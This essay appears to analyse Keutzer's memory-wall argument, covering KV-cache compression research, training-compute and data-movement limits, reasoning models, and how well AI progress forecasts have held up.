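Abbeel's claim was about where most computation happens, so growth in both places does not refute it. For large language models, the economics of batching support Abbeel's claim, since a phone has only one user. Keutzer's case is stronger where privacy, delay or a poor connection matters more than the cost per token. The interview was also a friendly setting for Keutzer's view, since its publisher, SiMa.ai, makes edge chips, and he praised Rangasayee's leadership in it.

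Rangasayee also asked whether transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, would become standard at the edge. Keutzer said he saw no sign that other kinds of algorithm would overtake neural networks, and that transformers were giving the best results in vision, audio and language. He thought this was partly sociological, because thousands of researchers were working to make transformers efficient. He concluded that chip designers had to plan for them.

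### From models to systems

In his keynote at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys on May 13, 2024, Keutzer turned from single models to the systems around them. The slides by Allport and colleagues open the argument with a story from an early-1990s workshop on low-power chips, where Keutzer offered an automatic way to cut delay and power by 20%. Bob Brodersen, another Berkeley professor, said he could cut them by a factor of 2,000 by rethinking the application. Keutzer writes that it took him ten years to see that Brodersen was right.

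Keutzer sees the AI equivalent as the "compound" system, in which one or more language models look up information and call other software. Such a system can use open models of up to 70 billion weights, which developers fine-tune (train further) on data from the task. Keutzer and colleagues expected it to beat a single large model on that task, at lower cost and with less delay. Their group's LLMCompiler, for example, turns a request into a graph of steps and runs the independent ones at the same time. To invite two people to a meeting, it looks up both email addresses in parallel, then creates the invitation.

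The memory wall affects how long users wait for a response. Allport and colleagues estimate the time per token by dividing the size of a model by the memory bandwidth of an A100, ignoring the time spent on arithmetic. This gives about 0.01 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights and 0.16 seconds for GPT-3, with 175 billion. They say that a business user wants an answer in about one second, even if the request requires ten or more calls to other software. In one second GPT-3 would write six tokens, hardly enough for one call. But the estimate assumes a single chip, and GPT-3's 350 GB would need at least five. Five chips working in parallel could be up to five times faster, so large models are not as slow as the slides suggest, though they cost more to run.

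The evidence that smaller models can compete on quality is weaker. NexusRaven-V2, a model with 13 billion weights from the startup Nexusflow, was more accurate than GPT-4 at calling software it had not seen before. But according to the same slide, results were acceptable on only two benchmarks. Leading models have also become much better at using tools since then, so beating GPT-4 does not show that a small model would beat them now.

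In the keynote, Allport and colleagues conclude that data and compute matter more than the design of the network, which fits awkwardly with Keutzer's career in network design. His group's SqueezeNet had only about 3 times as many weights as LeCun's 1998 network, but it had 20 times as many training images, and the GPU in the comparison was 7,500 times faster than LeCun's processor. Allport and colleagues also cite nine language models from 2020 to 2024, which have nearly the same design but were trained on anywhere from 300 billion tokens (GPT-3) to 15 trillion (Llama 3).

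### Recent work on the KV cache

The group has also kept working on single models, and much of its research in 2025 and 2026 is about the KV cache. *XQuant* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) applies rematerialization to the cache. A layer computes both its keys and its values from the same input, *X*. XQuant stores *X* instead, which halves the memory, and recomputes the keys and values for each new token. *X* also tolerates quantization better than the keys and values do. A variant called XQuant-CL stores mainly the small differences in *X* between one layer and the next.

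The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. KIVI is an earlier method that quantizes the keys and values themselves.

| Method | Memory, relative to a 16-bit KV cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit KV cache | 1.00 | 5.47 |
| KIVI, 2-bit | 0.14 | 6.42 |
| XQuant, 4-bit | 0.13 | 5.54 |
| XQuant-CL, 3-bit | 0.10 | 5.48 |
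| XQuant-CL, 2-bit | 0.08 | 5.57 |

A tenfold saving for a loss of 0.01 is impressive, but it takes a lot of compute. Some of the recomputation adds no time, because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while the weights load. Tomar and colleagues calculate that on an H100 this idle time is enough to handle recomputation for about 2,300 tokens across the whole batch, since users share the weights but not their caches.

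Past that point, recomputing the cache takes more time than it saves. Rebuilding one token's keys and values in one layer takes 4 × 4,096² operations, or about 67 million. This avoids reading 16,384 bytes of 16-bit cache, so the chip does 4,096 operations for each byte it doesn't read. The H100 in the paper's example can do only 378 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so recomputing the cache would take about 11 times as long as reading the uncompressed one. For this model, XQuant lets a chip hold longer texts or data for more users, but it would process long texts more slowly.

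The limit is higher, about 40,600 tokens, for Llama 3.1 8B, which already has a smaller cache. On that model, XQuant uses as much memory as ordinary quantization with the same number of bits but is more accurate. Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that their method may add delay on some hardware, and they expect it to become more useful as the gap between compute and bandwidth widens. The gap would have to widen a lot, since even Rubin, with 8-bit numbers, does only 911 operations per byte.

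*Quant VideoGen* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), on which Keutzer is a corresponding author, compresses the cache of video models, which grows much faster. For five seconds of low-resolution video, LongCat-Video needs a cache of about 34 GB, more than its weights (27 GB) and more than a top consumer graphics card can hold. Neighboring patches of a video tend to look alike, so Quant VideoGen groups similar tokens, subtracts each group's average, which removes most of the outliers, and stores what is left with 2 bits per number. The method shrinks the cache by up to 7 times, and generation takes less than 4% longer.

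Xi and colleagues say the cache limits a model's capability as well as raising its cost, because a model that stores less of the earlier video is worse at keeping people and scenes consistent. That seems right, but their method, Quant VideoGen, lowers image quality in longer videos. In one-minute tests with the model Matrix-Game-2, image quality fell from 0.68 with the full cache to 0.53 with Quant VideoGen. A later method, *QuantWM* (2026), scored 0.66, though its own developers ran the comparison.

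Theoretical savings can also disappear in real systems. Nvidia researchers gave an example in a June 2026 post on Nvidia's *Efficient AI* page. Some methods shrink the cache by deleting tokens, but serving software allocates memory in blocks, so deleting scattered tokens may not free any memory. Quantization avoids this problem because it shrinks the cached data for every token.

### Sponsors and business ties

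Keutzer has a financial interest in efficient AI. By 2023 he had advised or invested in more than 30 startups, and Rangasayee does not say whether SiMa.ai was one of them. Intel, Apple, Samsung and Panasonic sponsored his lab at the time of the 2024 paper. Two of XQuant's ten authors work for FuriosaAI, an AI chip maker that lists the paper among its own research. In the 2024 keynote, Keutzer featured products from Nexusflow and from SigIQ, a tutoring startup, and thanked colleagues at both.

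These ties matter little for the memory wall, which anyone can check against published chip specifications and which Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from it, also acknowledges. They matter more for the claims that small, specialized models can beat large ones and that the edge offers more diverse opportunities. Those claims rest more on Keutzer's judgment and a few chosen examples, and companies close to him stood to gain if customers believed them.

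## What the limits imply for AI progress, compared with compute-centric forecasts

Gholami and colleagues make two predictions about AI as a whole in their 2024 memory wall paper. They write that "no exponential can continue forever" and doubt that even the largest companies can keep multiplying the size of their models by 410 every two years. The quotation adapts the title of a 2003 talk by Gordon Moore, who added that "forever" can be delayed. They also predict that this growth, combined with the gap between compute and bandwidth, "will soon make it very challenging to train larger models" because the cost will rise exponentially.

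Neither prediction includes a date or covers what future models will be able to do. Keutzer seems never to have said when he expects AI to reach any particular level of ability. Concluding from the memory wall that AI progress will slow down therefore also requires an account of how AI's abilities depend on hardware. Compute-centric forecasts provide such an account, deriving future abilities mainly from growth in compute and in the efficiency of its use.

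### From chips to capabilities

These forecasts start from a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak compute rate × utilization × time

Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at full speed all 16,000 would have done about 10²⁶ operations. The run used about 4 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Utilization was therefore about 40%.

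Forecasters extend the trend in each factor and then adjust for algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of 3 each year, a fivefold increase in compute over one year would be equivalent to a 15-fold increase with the old methods.

The last step, from compute to abilities, is the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends the trends in benchmark scores, assuming that once models begin to improve at a task with scale, they will keep improving. It treats new algorithms largely as ways of putting more compute to use, but notes that a breakthrough could make progress faster than the trend. It does not predict when AI will match skilled people at every mental task, because benchmarks leave out some abilities and models were not yet improving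 at others.

The memory wall limits training compute by lowering utilization. If slow data delivery had cut Meta's utilization from 40% to 20%, the same training run would have needed twice as many chips or twice as much time. That would roughly double the cost, but a company with enough money could still buy the extra chips.

Memory production can also limit the number of chips. Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90% of the HBM produced in 2025. Memory made up about 63% of AI chip component costs in the last quarter of 2025, with a range of 54% to 73%, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Digital Today. Epoch AI points out that a shortage of HBM, or of the packaging that joins it to the processor, can slow the growth of compute. New factories can relieve this supply limit, but the memory wall would remain even if HBM were plentiful.

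### The 750-fold growth rate

Gholami and colleagues' claim about training depends heavily on their estimate of how fast compute was growing. Their figure of 750 times every two years comes from a selection of Transformer models released between 2018 and 2022, when developers were moving from fairly cheap research models to very expensive ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a much lower rate for leading language models of 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6 times. The last column of the table divides two years of growth by 3, the two-year gain in chip speed.

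| Estimate | Growth per year | Growth per two years | Left after faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | 27 times | 750 times | 250 times |
| Epoch AI, low end | 4 times | 16 times | 5 times |
| Epoch AI, central | 5 times | 25 times | 8 times |
| Epoch AI, high end | 6 times | 36 times | 12 times |

Finding another factor of 8 every two years is difficult, but much less so than finding a factor of 250. Part of it has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by 1.4 times a year, or about 2 times every two years, which leaves a factor of about 4 to come from more chips. Developers have little reason to train for more than about nine months, because newer hardware and methods would overtake the model, and they may reach that limit around 2027. After that, the number of chips would have to grow by the full factor of 8 every two years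 to maintain the trend.

The 750-fold rate did not last. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and two more rounds of 750-fold growth would have brought training runs to about 10³¹. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 20,000 times less. So Gholami and colleagues were right that this exponential growth would end. They were also right that costs would rise exponentially, since Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. But they seem to have underestimated how much companies would pay.

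### Scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year until 2030, and estimated the largest training run that each of several constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
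| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030. The run would use 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B but only about 200 times the power, because Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Llama's cluster drew up to 27 megawatts, so the 2030 run would need about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected power to limit training first, followed by chip production, which at the time depended mostly on packaging and HBM. The 2025 report reached a similar conclusion, projecting that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025.

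More recent work casts more doubt on compute growth at the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4 times a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI can keep growing faster than the total only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If both grew at OpenAI's pace and the world's stock kept tripling, they would have about 80% within five years. For the two labs to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Projects are also taking longer to complete as they get bigger, and Epoch AI had already argued in 2025 that these lead times would slow compute growth.

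Compute-centric forecasters also expect a slowdown, but mainly because of limits on money, power and construction. They do not expect progress to stop, since developers would still have the compute they already bought and chips would keep improving.

### Data movement in training

Bandwidth could still limit training before then. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could become before the chips spend too much time moving data. With H100 chips and the training methods of the time, utilization starts to fall at about 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives 2 × 10²⁸.

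This happens because each chip gets less to do at a time. A bigger model needs more training steps, and to fit them into three months, developers have to finish each step faster by dividing it among more chips. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows each takes about 2*d*³ operations, while the chip moves 3*d*² numbers to and from memory. With 16-bit numbers, that is *d*/3 operations per byte. An H100 needs about 296 operations per byte to run at full speed, so the matrices each chip multiplies must have at least about 900 rows. If developers divide the work into smaller matrices, the chips wait for memory, just as they do when they generate text for a single user.

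Chips also need bandwidth between them to exchange results. Because the H100's memory and links improved less than its arithmetic speed, the largest training run it can handle efficiently is smaller than the older A100's. This is probably the best evidence that Keutzer's argument applies to training as well as inference.

A company can push past this point if it accepts lower utilization. It cannot do the same with latency, the minimum delay each time chips exchange results. In Epoch AI's example, a model has 120 layers, each with two matrix multiplications, and every training step runs through the layers forward and then backward. With 9 microseconds of delay per multiplication, a step takes at least

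4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds

Three months therefore allow about 1.8 billion steps, or about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens at 4 million tokens per step. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion weights, and the largest run takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations. Adding chips does not raise these limits, because the steps have to happen one after another.

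Both limits depend on assumptions that may change. If developers can process more tokens per step without wasting them, training takes fewer steps and each chip gets more work. A study of batch sizes published just before the paper suggested that they can, and with its results, utilization falls at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimate that specialized links already on sale in 2024 could extend efficient training to about 10³⁰. But their model leaves out some of the data movement in a real Transformer, so its estimates are probably optimistic.

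As far as is publicly known, developers have not reached the first limit, 2 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest known data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, a quarter of the limit. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations. The forecast of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 is ten times the limit, so it depends on larger batches, better links or developers' willingness to waste a lot of compute.

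### Why reasoning models need bandwidth

Since late 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis explains that the model attempts each question from a few to hundreds of times, and training then favors the attempts that scored well. A large part of training is therefore now text generation, which depends on memory bandwidth far more than ordinary training does.

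Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, and that this cost about 20% as much as training the base model. R1 was an early reasoning model, and developers have since had strong reasons to spend proportionally more on reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is easier to batch than a chat service because no customer is waiting for the answer. But each chain of reasoning has its own KV cache, and long chains fill it up. Long chains are also slow to generate. At 42 tokens per second, the rate per user in the earlier DeepSeek V3 example, a model would need 6.6 hours to write a million tokens. More chips let a developer run more chains at once, but they speed up a single chain only if they can share the work without losing too much time to communication.

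Across the industry, however, total bandwidth has grown very quickly. Epoch AI puts the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million TB/s, growing 4.1 times a year. That is about 17 times every two years, compared with 1.6 times for a single chip's memory in Gholami and colleagues' data. Manufacturers achieved most of this growth by making more chips. The total amount of text that AI systems can produce can therefore grow enormously even while memory bandwidth limits each chip.

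### The case for a hardware limit

Some hardware researchers draw a stronger conclusion than Keutzer does. One is Kaushik Roy, an electrical engineer at Purdue University. In *AI is hitting a wall*, a May 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, he says that the memory wall slows AI systems, raises their costs and is "ultimately limiting progress." He proposes three remedies. The first is to do arithmetic inside or right next to the memory. The second is to imitate the brain with "spiking" networks, which compute only when their input changes. A drone with a camera that records only movement could use such a network to avoid obstacles without draining its battery. The third, which the industry already does on a large scale, is to use less precise arithmetic where small errors do no harm.

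The physical part of this case is strong. The memory on a chip no longer shrinks as fast as the logic circuits around it, so fitting more of a model on the chip gets harder. HBM delivers more data per second than ordinary memory, but the first byte takes just as long to arrive. Roy's examples of drones and medical devices also support the case, since these devices sometimes need results sooner than a data center can return them.

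The evidence that AI progress is slowing is much weaker. Roy's article contains no measurements of what models can do. Its main figure is that language models grew 5,000-fold in four years. That is about 70-fold every two years, far below the 410-fold rate in the 2024 paper. In January 2026, a skeptic could still cite the best model's score of under 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions. By September, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The tests are different, but the January score was a poor guide to what models could do by September.

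### How the forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

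| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
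| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | Apparently in September 2026 |

Some forecasts were about right or too high. Epoch AI found that the median prediction for the end of 2025 was about right on several benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years, was too fast, even according to two people who helped write it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on the scenario's numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

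Compute-centric forecasts predicted the growth of compute well, but were less accurate about abilities. In September 2025, *AI in 2030* cited proving a substantial new theorem without human help as a task where scaling had not yet brought much improvement. A year later, as Todd reports, AI had apparently solved a Millennium Prize problem, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Extrapolating from the growth of training compute would not have predicted such a jump. Epoch AI finds that its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Training compute grew at about the same rate throughout, so much of the acceleration probably came from a better way of using it.

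This evidence counts against the inference that a memory bottleneck would soon halt AI progress, but it does not refute Keutzer, who did not forecast benchmark scores. A bottleneck determines which part of a system is worth improving. Progress can still be fast if engineers improve that part, work around it or buy more of the whole system, and they did all three at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, even though memory still limits how fast a chip generates text.

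The successes of 2026 are consistent with the memory-wall diagnosis. Reasoning models made progress by generating far more text, and the same chips could have generated still more with faster memory. Nobody has measured how much sooner faster memory would have produced these results.
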